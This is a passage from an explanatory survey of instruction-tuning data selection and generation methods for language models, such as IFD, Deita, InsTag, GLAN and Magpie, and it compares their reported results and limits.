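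$L(A\mid Q)$ is the student's loss on the answer given the instruction, which is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. $L(A)$ is the loss on the same answer without the instruction. Suppose the loss is 2.0 without the instruction and 1.5 with it. The IFD is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75, so the instruction removes only a quarter of the loss. If the loss with the instruction were 0.4, the IFD would be 0.2. The student would already be using the instruction well and would have little left to learn from the example.

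A score above 1 means that seeing the instruction makes the answer less likely. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the answer doesn't match the instruction, and discard the example. They keep the examples with the highest scores below 1.

The division matters because an answer may have a high loss for reasons unrelated to the instruction. An answer full of rare surnames, for example, is hard to predict whatever the question. When Li and colleagues selected examples by $L(A\mid Q)$ alone, the models trained on them did much worse than the original Alpaca.

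The researchers first group the instructions into 100 clusters by embedding, take ten examples from each, and briefly train the student on them so that it learns roughly what an instruction is. They then use this student to score the entire dataset. Finally, they fine-tune the untouched base model on the highest-scoring 5% or 10%.

LLaMA 7B trained on a selected subset of about 5% of the Alpaca data beat the original Alpaca model when GPT-4 judged their answers, while models trained on random samples of 5%, 10% and 15% all did worse than the original. People preferred the model trained on selected data in 49 of 100 comparisons, preferred the original in 26 and rated 25 as ties. On the WizardLM dataset, which has harder instructions and answers from ChatGPT, a model trained on the top 10% did about as well as one trained on the full set (37 wins, 32 ties, 31 losses).

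The benchmark scores again suggest a loss of knowledge. Training on the top 5% of Alpaca raised the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 42.65 to 53.92, but lowered the MMLU score from 41.73 to 36.51. The MMLU drop was larger than with AlpaGasus, which used a larger dataset. In a later test with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, however, the selected data produced a higher MMLU score (55.65 against 54.05).

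Li and colleagues also looked at which tasks get high IFD scores. In the top 5%, the most common combinations of verb and object were "write story" (119 examples), "generate story" (98) and "generate list" (66). "Rewrite sentence" (155) and "edit sentence" (89) dominated the bottom 5%. They conclude that IFD picks out tasks that need creativity and deep understanding.

The formula suggests a simpler reason. If the task is to correct the punctuation in a sentence, the instruction contains nearly the whole answer, so the loss drops almost to zero once the student is given the instruction. A request for a story leaves nearly every word open. The loss stays high even if the student writes excellent stories, because it can't predict which story the teacher wrote. A high IFD can therefore mean that a task is open-ended rather than difficult.

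This makes IFD a poor guide to coverage. In a map of the Alpaca instruction embeddings, the high-scoring examples sit in separate regions from the low-scoring ones. Li and colleagues present this as evidence against the belief that selected data should cover the full range of instructions. It shows that a narrower set can score well with a judge on their tests, but people also ask chatbots to edit sentences, and ranking by IFD removes most examples of that task.

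### A smaller scorer

Running a 7-billion-parameter model twice over every example takes time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Superfiltering* that GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, could do the scoring instead. It scored Alpaca in 8 minutes, compared with 161 minutes for LLaMA 2 7B.

They also changed the formula but kept the name. Their IFD is a ratio of perplexities, and perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. Losses of 1.5 and 2.0 now give $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, instead of 0.75. This can change the order of the examples. Dividing the losses ranks an example with losses of 3.0 and 4.0 above one with losses of 0.3 and 0.5 (0.75 versus 0.60), but dividing the perplexities ranks it below (0.37 versus 0.82).

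GPT-2 and LLaMA 2 ranked Alpaca's examples similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). The correlation was about 0.8 on two datasets with better answers. But selection takes examples from the top of the list, where the rankings were less similar. The two models' top 5% overlapped by only 24% to 42%, depending on the dataset.

Models trained on the 5% of Alpaca selected by GPT-2 or by LLaMA 2 still beat the model trained on all of it. Li and colleagues score a model by subtracting its losses to the full-data model from its wins, dividing by the number of prompts and adding 1, so that 1 means a draw. GPT-2's selection scored 1.13 and LLaMA 2's scored 1.30. A random 5% scored 0.94, only slightly worse than the full dataset. Much of Alpaca was evidently redundant, so matching the full dataset with a small subset is an easier test for a ranker than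 it appears.

The advantage also depended on the teacher. When people compared the models, the one trained on GPT-2's selection from Alpaca won 50 times, tied 18 and lost 32. With GPT-4's answers to the same instructions, the result was 49 wins, 5 ties and 46 losses. Similarly, a model trained on the 13,721 examples that the AlpaGasus filter kept from GPT-4's answers performed comparably to one trained on the full set. Matching the full set with a small part of it saves training time, but it is not evidence that the other examples did harm.

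### Making the data harder

A ranker can only find difficult examples if the pool contains some. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, a way to turn easy instructions into hard ones. ChatGPT rewrites an instruction using one of six prompts picked at random. Five make it harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general ideas with specific ones, requiring more reasoning steps, or adding complicated input such as a table or code. The sixth asks for a new instruction in the same domain but on a rarer topic. The prompt for adding a constraint allows only 10 to 20 extra words, so the difficulty rises gradually.

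ChatGPT also answers each new instruction. The pipeline then drops rewrites that add nothing, that copy phrases from the rewriting prompt, or that lead to an empty reply. It also drops a rewrite if the answer is under 80 words and contains "sorry", since that usually means ChatGPT struggled to respond. This limits how difficult the tasks can be, because the filter removes any task that ChatGPT openly fails to complete.

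Four rounds of rewriting turned the 52,000 Alpaca instructions into 250,000. The researchers trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of these and compared it with Vicuna, a model trained on 70,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. Human judges preferred the model trained on rewritten instructions, by 12.4 percentage points on the researchers' own test and 3.8 on Vicuna's. However, *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) reports that overly complex instructions lowered the performance of models trained on them, and that a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters produced more useful rewrites than one with 70 billion.

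### Deita

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, used the rewriting method to build a ranker, Deita. They had noticed that ChatGPT gives most examples similar scores when it scores them one at a time. So they took 2,000 Alpaca instructions and had ChatGPT make each one harder five times in a row, which gave six versions in a known order of difficulty. ChatGPT then ranked and scored all six side by side. They trained a LLaMA 7B model on these scores to predict the complexity of any instruction.

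They built a quality scorer the same way, except that ChatGPT improved the answer five times instead of complicating the instruction. An example's final score is its complexity multiplied by its quality. A difficult instruction (complexity 5) with a poor answer (quality 2) scores 10, less than the 12 for an easier instruction (complexity 3) with a better answer (quality 4).

Deita then goes through the examples from the highest score down and skips any whose embedding is too similar to that of an example already chosen. The threshold is 0.9. The paper calls this number a distance and keeps examples below it, which taken literally would keep near-duplicates, but the rule makes sense if the number is a cosine similarity. Deita stops after selecting 6,000 examples.

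Liu and colleagues tested their scorers and several others on two pools. The strong pool had 300,000 examples from the best chat datasets of the time, and the weak one had 100,000 from older datasets, including Alpaca. The student was a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, tested on MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which GPT-4 grades the student's replies from 1 to 10.

| Basis for choosing 6,000 examples | Strong pool | Weak pool |
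|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest answers | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| ChatGPT's grade for accuracy, from 50,000 | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Deita complexity, from 50,000 | 5.73 | 5.29 |
| Deita complexity, from the whole pool | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Deita quality, from 50,000 | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Deita quality, from the whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |

Selecting examples with both scorers and the duplicate check gave a score of 6.46 on the strong pool. Mistral 7B, a better base model, scored 7.22 when trained on 6,000 selected examples and 5.89 when trained on 10,000 random ones. Liu and colleagues also report that 3,000 selected examples worked about as well as all 300,000, and that adding more eventually lowered the score.

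The older methods did badly here. Grading by ChatGPT, as in AlpaGasus, did worse than random selection in both pools. IFD did about as well as random selection in the strong pool and far worse in the weak one. Liu and colleagues found that selecting by perplexity picked very short answers. Something similar may have happened with IFD, since the weak pool included traditional language tasks, many with answers of only a few words.

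Deita's gains need some qualification. When the scorers selected from only 50,000 examples of the strong pool, neither did noticeably better than chance. They did better only with all 300,000, when they could discard 98% of the data. In the weak pool, taking the longest answers worked about as well as using the quality scorer. A conversation's complexity score is the sum of its turns' scores, so four easy turns can outrank a single hard request. Favoring conversations with more turns helps on a test made of conversations, whether or not the examples are harder.

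LIMA's data did poorly in the same experiments. The 13-billion-parameter student scored 4.29 after training on LIMA's 1,000 carefully hand-picked examples, against 5.84 after training on 6,000 random examples of chatbot data from the strong pool. LIMA's lack of conversations may explain part of the difference.

### Rankers in 2026

Recent rankers mostly score an instruction by how models respond to it, so they depend less on a single reference answer. *CrowdSelect* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from 100,000 instructions, each with answers from 19 models, all scored by reward models, which predict how much people would like an answer. It calculates three measures from these scores. Difficulty is high when the average score is low. Separability is the variance of the scores, which is high when some models do well and others badly. Stability measures how closely the scores within each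 family of models follow the models' sizes. The method combines the three, giving stability double weight, and takes equal numbers of examples from ten clusters.

The students were four models with 3 billion parameters. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 6.20 before the extra training, 6.36 after training on random examples and 7.10 after training on the selected ones. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, it scored 74.8% with random examples and 85.5% with selected ones. Qwen2.5 3B Instruct's MT-Bench score fell from 7.14 to 6.79 with random data and barely changed with selected data (7.13), although the selected data did improve its Arena-Hard score.

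Much of CrowdSelect's gain comes from the answers. It pairs each chosen instruction with the highest-scoring of its 19 answers, while the random baseline takes instructions and answers at random. For the Llama base model, random examples scored 4.406 on MT-Bench. The selected instructions scored 4.613 with random answers and 5.125 with the best ones, so choosing the instructions accounted for less than a third of the improvement. A ranker's success can evidently also depend on the test. For all four students, IFD, which Li and colleagues included for comparison, did worse than random on MT-Bench but better on Arena-Hard.

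Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, use only the student. It answers each instruction five times with a lot of randomness, and the method turns the answers into embeddings of length 1. Two numbers describe how the answers are spread:

$$D=1-\lVert\mu\rVert^2 \qquad I=1-\frac{\gamma_1}{\sum_j \gamma_j}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the five embeddings. If the answers are identical, $\mu$ has length 1 and $D$ is 0. As the embeddings point in more different directions, $\mu$ gets shorter and $D$ rises. Each $\gamma_j$ is the amount of variation along one direction, and $\gamma_1$ is the largest. If 90% of the variation lies along a single direction, $I$ is 0.1. $I$ is meant to distinguish five variants of one answer, which tend to differ in one way, from five different answers, which differ in several. The final score is $0.6D+0.4I$, and the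 method takes the highest scores within each of 1,000 clusters.

This reverses the agreement check in *DS²-Instruct*, which discarded an instruction if the teacher's answers to it differed too much. Disagreement among the teacher's answers may mean that they are unreliable, but a student whose answers disagree may have something to learn.

Li and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from each of three pools: 52,000 Alpaca instructions with GPT-4's answers, 70,000 examples from WizardLM, and 100,000 examples with step-by-step reasoning. They trained two models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and averaged five training runs for each result. They tested the models on six reasoning, knowledge and coding benchmarks that don't use an LLM judge, which could favor one style over another. The selected examples beat random ones for every pool and model, by 3.7 to 6.5 points with Llama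 and 2.3 to 2.9 with Qwen. They also beat the full pools.

This is better evidence for selection than most of the earlier results, but the method is very sensitive to its settings. On the Alpaca pool, Llama scored 50.85 with the default settings and 46.06 with random data. The score fell to 46.23 with 500 clusters instead of 1,000, and to 45.91 with 2,000. Using only $D$ or only $I$ gave scores below 44, worse than random data. A peak that narrow can mean that the researchers tuned the settings to these benchmarks. However, the same settings also worked on the other pools and with the other student. A developer with different data would still have to test whether they work there.

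Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, measure how much one example helps with others. For each candidate, they find related examples, use Deita's complexity scorer to choose a varied set of complex ones, and calculate the IFD of each as a ratio of perplexities. Then they add the candidate to the prompt as a demonstration and recalculate each IFD. If the IFD of a related example falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the candidate's influence on it is 0.10. Influence on less similar examples counts for more because it suggests that the help is general. The method ranks candidates by their average influence and skips any that are too similar to one already chosen.

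Han and Huang trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 10% of the Alpaca instructions with GPT-4's answers, and on 10% of WizardLM. On the scale used in *Superfiltering*, where 1 is a tie with the model trained on the full dataset, the models trained on the selected data scored between 1.17 and 1.31. But models trained on data selected by plain IFD scored between 1.19 and 1.29 and were slightly ahead in one of the four comparisons. The main results include four rival selection methods but no random 10%, so they don't establish how much of the gain comes from the ranking and how much from training on less data.

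The same experiments test whether difficult examples are the most instructive, an assumption behind many of these rankers. Han and Huang report positive correlations between difficulty and influence, at 0.39 for the Alpaca instructions and 0.26 for WizardLM, although they describe the correlation as negative in their summary. The connection nearly disappears at the top of the rankings. Only 10.1% of the hardest tenth of the Alpaca instructions are also in the most influential tenth, close to the 10% expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

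## The case for covering every domain

Filters and rankers can't add a missing subject, so some researchers first list the subjects and tasks that users might bring, count how much of each a dataset contains, and have the teacher model write what is missing. They filter afterwards, preferably within each category, so that the filter can't remove a larger share of one subject than of the others, which happened to programming in AlpaGasus.

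Leaving a subject out of the instruction data does not always make the student model worse at it, since the model may have learned the subject in pre-training. A project on German law is relevant to this point and to what a filter can and can't do.

### Four kinds of legal question

Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, fine-tuned two models to answer questions about German statutes. They first gave GPT-4 one section of a statute at a time, with a single prompt requesting questions and answers. Under one section of the Civil Code, possession passes to a dead person's heir. GPT-4 turned this into a question about which law and provision govern the inheritability of possession, in wording that few clients would use.

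They then planned four levels of question. First-level questions are about what a section of the law means. Second-level questions are worded as a client would word them, without naming the law. For example, the sole heir of a dead brother wants to know whether to wait for a court before collecting the brother's belongings. Third-level questions describe a short scenario, such as one where a tenant dies, the flat stays locked, and an acquaintance removes some valuables, arguing that the heir doesn't possess them yet. Fourth-level questions require several sections of the law to answer.

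Working only from the statute, a reviewer model then deletes any pair whose question can't be answered from the text, whose answer goes beyond the text, or that repeats another pair. It cut 31,777 candidates to 23,905, mostly by removing repetitive questions from the first two levels, and kept all 441 from the fourth. Because the reviewer is "strictly subtractive", as Bashir and colleagues put it, it could not have added the client's questions if the plan had left them out.

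These are the scores, in percent, on questions about the Civil Code:

| Student | Training data | Open questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 39.2 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single prompt | 37.6 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Four levels, reviewed | 59.2 | 68.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 36.8 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Single prompt | 46.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Four levels, reviewed | 76.4 | 75.1 |

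On questions about messier legal documents from the web, the single-prompt data lowered Llama's score from 43.0 to 35.4, while the planned data raised it to 55.4. But no reviewer filtered the single-prompt data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the question types from the effect of the filtering.

The test questions also come from sections that were not in the training data, so the student models can't have learned those sections from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning probably taught them to answer a client using law they had already learned, which would explain why scores rose much more on the open questions than on the multiple-choice ones. The study is therefore better evidence for covering many kinds of task than for covering many subjects.

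### Counting what a dataset contains

Developers need to audit their data before they can plan for missing material. In the simplest kind of audit, a program finds each instruction's main verb and its direct object, then lists the pairs by frequency. Xu and colleagues used this method on the seven datasets they made with *DS²-Instruct*. The number of different pairs ranged from 1,630 for competition mathematics to 6,834 for medical exams. The method is easy to run and exposes heavy repetition, but it reveals little about which subjects a dataset covers, because "write an essay on tort law" and "write an essay on sonata form" both count as "write essay".

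Clustering by embedding can separate those two essays. A program converts each instruction to an embedding and groups the ones that lie close together, then a person or a model reads a few from each group and names it. Niu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Tags to Trees* that the groups can be hard to interpret. Instructions may be close together because they concern the same subject, or because they are all polite one-line questions. The researcher also usually chooses the number of groups, and if there are too few, a small subject is grouped with a larger, similar one.

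A third method attaches labels that people can read. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, had ChatGPT read each request and list tags for everything the user wants, with a short explanation of each tag. A request for a program might get one tag for coding, one for the output format and one for error handling. There is no fixed list, so ChatGPT can tag whatever turns up. On the open datasets of the time, this gave more than 100,000 different tags, many of them variants of one another. Lu and colleagues reduced the list in stages:

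| Step | Tags left |
|---|---|
| Drop tags used fewer than 20 times | 8,541 |
| Ignore capitals, special characters and word endings | 7,157 |
| Merge tags with similar embeddings, such as "request for information" and "information request" | 6,587 |

They also merged tags that nearly always occur together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem". GPT-4 checked 2,000 tagged requests and found no wrong tag in 96.1% of them. It also checked whether 2,000 tags kept the same meaning across requests, and found that 86.6% did.

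Lu and colleagues measure a dataset's diversity as the share of all 6,587 tags that appear in it, and its complexity as the average number of tags per request. Suppose a dataset has three requests, the first tagged "coding" and "sorting", the second "coding", and the third "translation", "French" and "poetry". It contains five different tags, or 0.08% of the total, and averages two per request. Datasets for mathematics and programming had low diversity but high complexity. The version of Alpaca that the WizardLM researchers had rewritten to be harder was more complex than the original, as expected.

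The tags can also guide selection. Lu and colleagues pooled four datasets with 306,044 examples, sorted them by number of tags, and went through the list taking only examples that added a new tag. They repeated this, each time starting with an empty tag list, until they had 6,000 examples. The selection covered every tag in the pool and averaged 16.6 tags per example, compared with 4.5 in the whole pool. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on it scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, while the best version of Vicuna, trained on 125,000 examples, scored 6.39. However, a random sample of 6,000 examples contained 71.9% of the tags, and in a separate test, scores hardly changed between 50% and 90% coverage.

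The number of tags is only a rough guide to depth. "Prove Fermat's Last Theorem" might get two tags, while a request for a cheerful email in French about parking, with three bullet points, might get six. The first step of the clean-up, which removes tags with fewer than 20 uses, also works against the purpose of the audit. Most of those tags were probably noise, but the step would remove rare subjects too.

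Results can also depend heavily on the tagger. Lu and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate ChatGPT's tagging. When Niu and colleagues tested it on 100 requests, their LLM judge accepted only 25% of its tags as correct, compared with 82% for a tagger they had trained themselves. Niu and colleagues designed both the test and the higher-scoring tagger, but the gap is still very large for a tool meant to measure what a dataset contains.

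### Coverage compared with what?

A claim that a dataset covers 90% of domains needs a list of domains. If $T$ is the set of domains in the dataset and $R$ is the reference list, coverage is

$$\frac{|T\cap R|}{|R|}$$

Coverage is the share of domains on a reference list that also appear in a dataset. Lu and colleagues took their list from the datasets they were auditing. If none of those datasets mentions beekeeping, the list has no tag for it, and its absence doesn't lower measured coverage. Finding a gap that all the datasets share requires a list from another source.

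The ratio also ignores proportions. Take a dataset that is 70% mathematics, 10% programming, 10% law and 10% medicine. Measured against a list of those four domains, its coverage is 100%, and it would still be 100% with a single example of law. Entropy measures how evenly the examples are spread:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of domain $i$. Mathematics contributes 0.7 × 0.357, or about 0.25, and each of the other three domains contributes 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.23, for a total entropy of 0.94. Four equal shares would give 1.39. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy converts it into a number of domains. Since $e^{0.94}$ is about 2.6, the dataset is as spread out as one with 2.6 evenly filled domains, out of a possible four.

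Entropy doesn't measure whether the right domain is the largest. If law had 70% and mathematics 10%, the result would be the same. Whether 2.6 is bad also depends on the reference list, for which there are three common choices.

The first is a taxonomy of human knowledge. The example dataset would cover only a few percent of a list of over a hundred academic disciplines. A taxonomy can reveal subjects that nobody thought of including, but it tends to follow the school curriculum, which leaves out everyday tasks such as making an email less rude.

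The second is a log of real requests. If 70% of users' questions were about mathematics, the example dataset would match them, and evening it out would make it worse. However, a log represents only the people who used one service at one time. A hospital planning a chatbot for nurses would learn little from programmers' requests. People may also stop asking for things the chatbot does badly.

The third is the test used to evaluate the student model. If it contains only mathematics, the 30% of the dataset outside mathematics is wasted. Matching the data to the test is the surest way to raise the score, but a high score is then weaker evidence of how the student will do on anything else.

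### Audits of two large mixtures

*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) audited two of the largest open instruction datasets. The dataset used to train Tulu 3 has 940,000 examples, and SmolTalk, which Hugging Face built for very small models, has 1.04 million. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters assigned each example to one of 12 task categories and graded the request and the answer, failing on fewer than 3% of the examples.

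| | Tulu 3 | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36% | 23% |
| Information seeking | 25% | 20% |
| Coding | 15% | 13% |
| Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice | about 10% | about 30% |
| Conversations with more than one exchange | 5% | 70% |

Both sets had clear requests, with more than 80% rated good or excellent, so they would have seemed about equally good if judged on quality alone. But a student trained on Tulu 3's data would get very little practice at follow-up questions, and almost no practice at follow-up questions in mathematics. Some of the imbalance was deliberate, because Tulu 3's developers wanted a model that was strong at mathematics and coding.

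Djuhera and colleagues then tried to combine the two. They took a representative 100,000 examples from each and kept only those with top grades, which left about 80,000. The share of information seeking fell to 12%. Llama 3.1 8B trained on this selection scored 48.8% on HumanEval, the programming test, compared with 50.6% for the Tulu 3 sample and 52.4% for the SmolTalk sample. It also did worse than when trained on either sample on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit.

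Next they relaxed the grades slightly for categories that had lost too much, which brought back 3,000 examples. The HumanEval score rose to 51.2%, a gain of four correct programs, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 66.6% to 69.5%. The score on IFEval, the main reason for the change, fell from 64.4% to 63.9%, although it rose by three points with a smaller student. The average over 14 tests rose by only 0.2 points and was still below that of the SmolTalk sample.

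With the same recipe applied to the full datasets, the result was TuluTalk, with 808,000 examples. These are the average scores of the students:

| Student | Tulu 3 | SmolTalk | TuluTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.32 | 51.38 | 51.62 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 35.16 | 35.49 | 35.89 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32.45 | 31.92 | 32.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.67 | 47.61 | 48.94 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 47.68 | 47.85 | 48.34 |

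TuluTalk came first with all five student models, which is unlikely to be luck, but never by more than half a point. Mixing two datasets with different strengths might have produced the same gain without any grading. The main comparisons don't include a random mixture of the same size, which would have tested this.

### Searching for rare subjects

In *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) audited existing datasets to decide what to generate. They pooled about 7 million examples and used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to tag the knowledge and skills each one requires. After merging similar tags and dropping those used fewer than 100 times, they had 21,378 tags. GPT-4 grouped the 1,000 most common into broad domains, and the Qwen model assigned the rest.

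About 1.2 million examples served as seeds. These included every example with a tag that occurred fewer than 200 times, and 30% of those with a tag that occurred between 200 and 500 times. The rest were examples with more than four tags, examples that were unusually hard for a Llama 2 model to predict, and examples on which the model's loss fell least after fine-tuning. A strong model used the WizardLM method to rewrite the seeds to be harder or more varied, and continued them as conversations.

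In a final step, a model trained on this data answered questions from the same distribution, and a stronger model compared its answers with the reference answers. When the stronger model found a weak skill, it wrote new questions to practise that skill. The finished dataset, Infinity Instruct Subject, has about 1.5 million examples.

This is close to the full programme of auditing first and then generating. But a tag was kept only if it was used at least 100 times, so any subject in fewer than about one in 70,000 examples went undetected. The search for rare subjects also covered only existing datasets, so it could increase the share of a neglected subject but would find a completely missing one only by accident.

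To compare how widely different datasets spread, Du and colleagues took 20,000 instructions from each, converted them to embeddings and projected them onto a two-dimensional map of 200 by 200 cells. They then calculated the entropy across the cells, as for the four domains above. Alpaca scored 4.37, Magpie 4.98 and Infinity Instruct Subject 5.02. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 5.02 corresponds to about 150 evenly filled cells. The projection distorts distances, so small differences on such a map mean little.

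Llama 3 8B trained on the new dataset won 36.2% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an LLM judge. It won 22.7% when trained on Magpie and 14.6% when trained on 652,000 conversations from WildChat. The answers in these datasets come from different teachers, so the improvement can't all be attributed to wider coverage. Du and colleagues also report that scores rose with coverage among subsets of equal size.

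### Synthetic data and real requests

The same map includes a sample of real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The sample's entropy was 4.65, equivalent to about 104 evenly filled cells and well below that of both Magpie and Infinity Instruct Subject. Real people evidently ask for some things often, so a developer who maximises entropy will, past a certain point, move away from what users ask. That may be right for a model that should handle unusual requests, but it is a different goal from serving typical ones.

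In *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025) sorted examples from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Nearly 30% were about coding, about twice the share in Tulu 3 or SmolTalk. The comparison is inexact because the categories differ, and people who share their conversations may be more interested in programming than most. Even so, an audit against ShareGPT would find too little code in Tulu 3, although Tulu 3 looks heavily technical next to SmolTalk.

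Synthetic datasets can be as broad as real ones. UltraChat contains no human requests, but in Lu and colleagues' audit, both it and ShareGPT were among the most diverse and complex datasets. Each also contained a large share of the tags found in the other datasets. However, these tags only record what a request is about, so they don't show whether synthetic requests are as messily written as real ones.

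### Writing to a plan

UltraChat is an early example of planned generation. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides everything people might want from a chatbot into three parts: asking questions about the world, writing something new, and working on an existing text.

For the first part, ChatGPT listed 30 broad topics and 30 to 50 subtopics for each. It wrote 10 questions on every subtopic and 10 more based on each of those, which makes roughly 100,000 to 165,000 questions. Ding and colleagues also had ChatGPT write about 35 questions on each of the 10,000 people, places and things that appear most often in Wikipedia. These Wikipedia-based questions make up most of the first part, so its coverage leans towards subjects that are already famous.

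For the second part, ChatGPT wrote instructions for 20 types of text and made most of the instructions more detailed. For the third part, Ding and colleagues gave ChatGPT real passages from the web so that it didn't have to invent the material, and it wrote five tasks for each passage.

Two copies of ChatGPT then continued each conversation, one of them playing the user. The "user" tended to start acting as an assistant, so the researchers gave it a personality to play. They also removed most of its thank-yous because it was more polite than real people.

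The result was 1.47 million conversations with an average of 3.8 exchanges. With ChatGPT as the judge, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on them scored 9.02 out of 10, and Vicuna, trained on a much smaller set of real users' conversations, scored 8.96. That difference is within the noise for a test of a few hundred questions, so the planned conversations worked about as well as the real ones.

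GLAN, from Microsoft and several universities, uses a much more detailed plan. *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch* (Li, Dong et al., 2024) describes how GPT-4 generated a taxonomy of human knowledge and skills, including trades such as retailing. People voted on which entries to keep, leaving 126 disciplines. GPT-4 then listed 100 to 200 subjects for each discipline and wrote a syllabus for each subject, with 10 to 30 class sessions and about five key concepts per session.

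To make a question, the program picks one or two sessions and up to five of their concepts, and GPT-4 writes a homework problem that uses them. A session with five concepts has 31 possible selections, and two such sessions have 575 that draw on both. A syllabus with 20 such sessions has 190 pairs, so it allows more than 100,000 combinations. GLAN has 10 million questions in all, or roughly 400 to 800 per subject, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers.

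After this training on broad data, Mistral 7B's score rose from 43.4 to 80.8 on GSM8K, a mathematics test, from 28.0 to 48.8 on HumanEval, and from 53.9 to 81.1 on the harder part of ARC, a school science test. A version of Mistral that other researchers trained only on mathematics reached 77.7 on GSM8K but fell to 51.0 on ARC. This is good evidence that broad data can nearly match or beat specialised data in its own field without the losses elsewhere.

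However, GLAN raised Mistral's MMLU score only from 62.3 to 62.9, although the taxonomy was meant to cover academic knowledge. The homework may have taught Mistral to work through problems in many fields without adding much knowledge of them. The tests also resemble homework, so they don't measure whether GLAN prepared the model for other things people want from a chatbot.

Developers can also vary the person who is asking. The teacher receives a short description of someone, such as a night-shift nurse or a retired beekeeper, and writes a request that this person might make. Persona Hub, a collection from 2024, has a billion such descriptions derived automatically from web text. Djuhera and colleagues report that the developers of Tulu 3 used personas with GPT-4o to fill gaps in instruction following, mathematics, coding and safety. Personas can bring in situations that a list of subjects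 would miss, but they can also lead the teacher to rely on stereotypes. For a nurse, it will probably write questions about medicine and overlook other things nurses need help with, such as tax returns.

Magpie generates instruction data without a plan for which topics to cover. Chat models learn a format in which special markers show who is speaking. Magpie gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continues by writing a request. Magpie then sends this request back to the model to get an answer. Because the prompt contains no topic or example, the requests are a sample of what the model predicts users will ask.

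On Du and colleagues' map, Magpie was spread out almost as widely as their own carefully planned dataset. In their tests, a student trained on 300,000 Magpie examples did far better than one trained on 208,000 from UltraChat, though Magpie had the advantage of a newer teacher. A strong chat model may already generate a fairly broad range of the questions people ask. Without a plan, however, a developer can't tell it to write more about a subject it covers too little.

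### Planning within one domain

A dataset that covers many subjects can still have gaps within each one. *DS²-Instruct* starts with a description of a domain and 50 keywords from the teacher model. In each of 100 rounds, the teacher is shown a random selection of the keywords so far and adds up to five concepts that are more basic and five that are more advanced. If the selection includes "bond duration", for example, the teacher might add "interest rate" as a more basic concept and "portfolio immunisation" as a more advanced one. The program then searches human-written documents, including court opinions, research papers and Wikipedia articles, for passages related to the keywords, and the teacher extracts any terms missing from the list.

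The search matters because a teacher model that omits a topic when writing questions may also omit it when writing the plan. In a test on four datasets, Xu and colleagues found that student models did better with keywords from both the teacher and the documents than with keywords from the teacher alone. They acknowledge that the documents cover well-known topics better than new or obscure ones.

The teacher writes questions about single keywords and about pairs, at different levels of Bloom's taxonomy. Xu and colleagues trained three models on 6,000 examples for each of seven tests, in finance, medicine, science, logic and mathematics. These are the average scores:

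| Training data | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 14.3 | 9.7 |
| Self-Instruct with expert seeds | 51.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 |
| *DS²-Instruct* | 55.0 | 42.8 | 37.8 |

Much of the improvement in the two weaker models probably came from learning how to respond. In this study, training raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 14.8 to 42.8. But Li and colleagues measured 43.4 for the untrained Mistral 7B when they tested GLAN, presumably with a different prompt. Qwen could already do the tests, so its gain of six points is a more realistic estimate of what the plan contributed.

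### Selecting within categories

Generation usually produces more examples than a developer needs, so even supporters of coverage have to select. Niu and colleagues select examples using a tree of tags. Their tagger gives each example very specific labels, such as "matrix decomposition". A program clusters the labels, and a language model names each cluster, removes duplicates and moves misplaced labels. The program then repeatedly groups the clusters into broader ones, so that "matrix decomposition" ends up under "linear algebra".

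Each example gets a score that combines Deita's ratings for quality and complexity, and this score counts toward the totals for the example's tags and the branches above them. A tag or branch with a total score of $x$ has a value of $x^{0.85}$, so each additional example on a topic adds less. If every example scores 1, the first on a topic adds 1 to the value, the second about 0.80, the tenth 0.61 and the hundredth 0.43. The method repeatedly takes the example that would add the most value. An outstanding example on a common topic can therefore still be chosen over a poor one on a rare topic, which a fixed quota would prevent.

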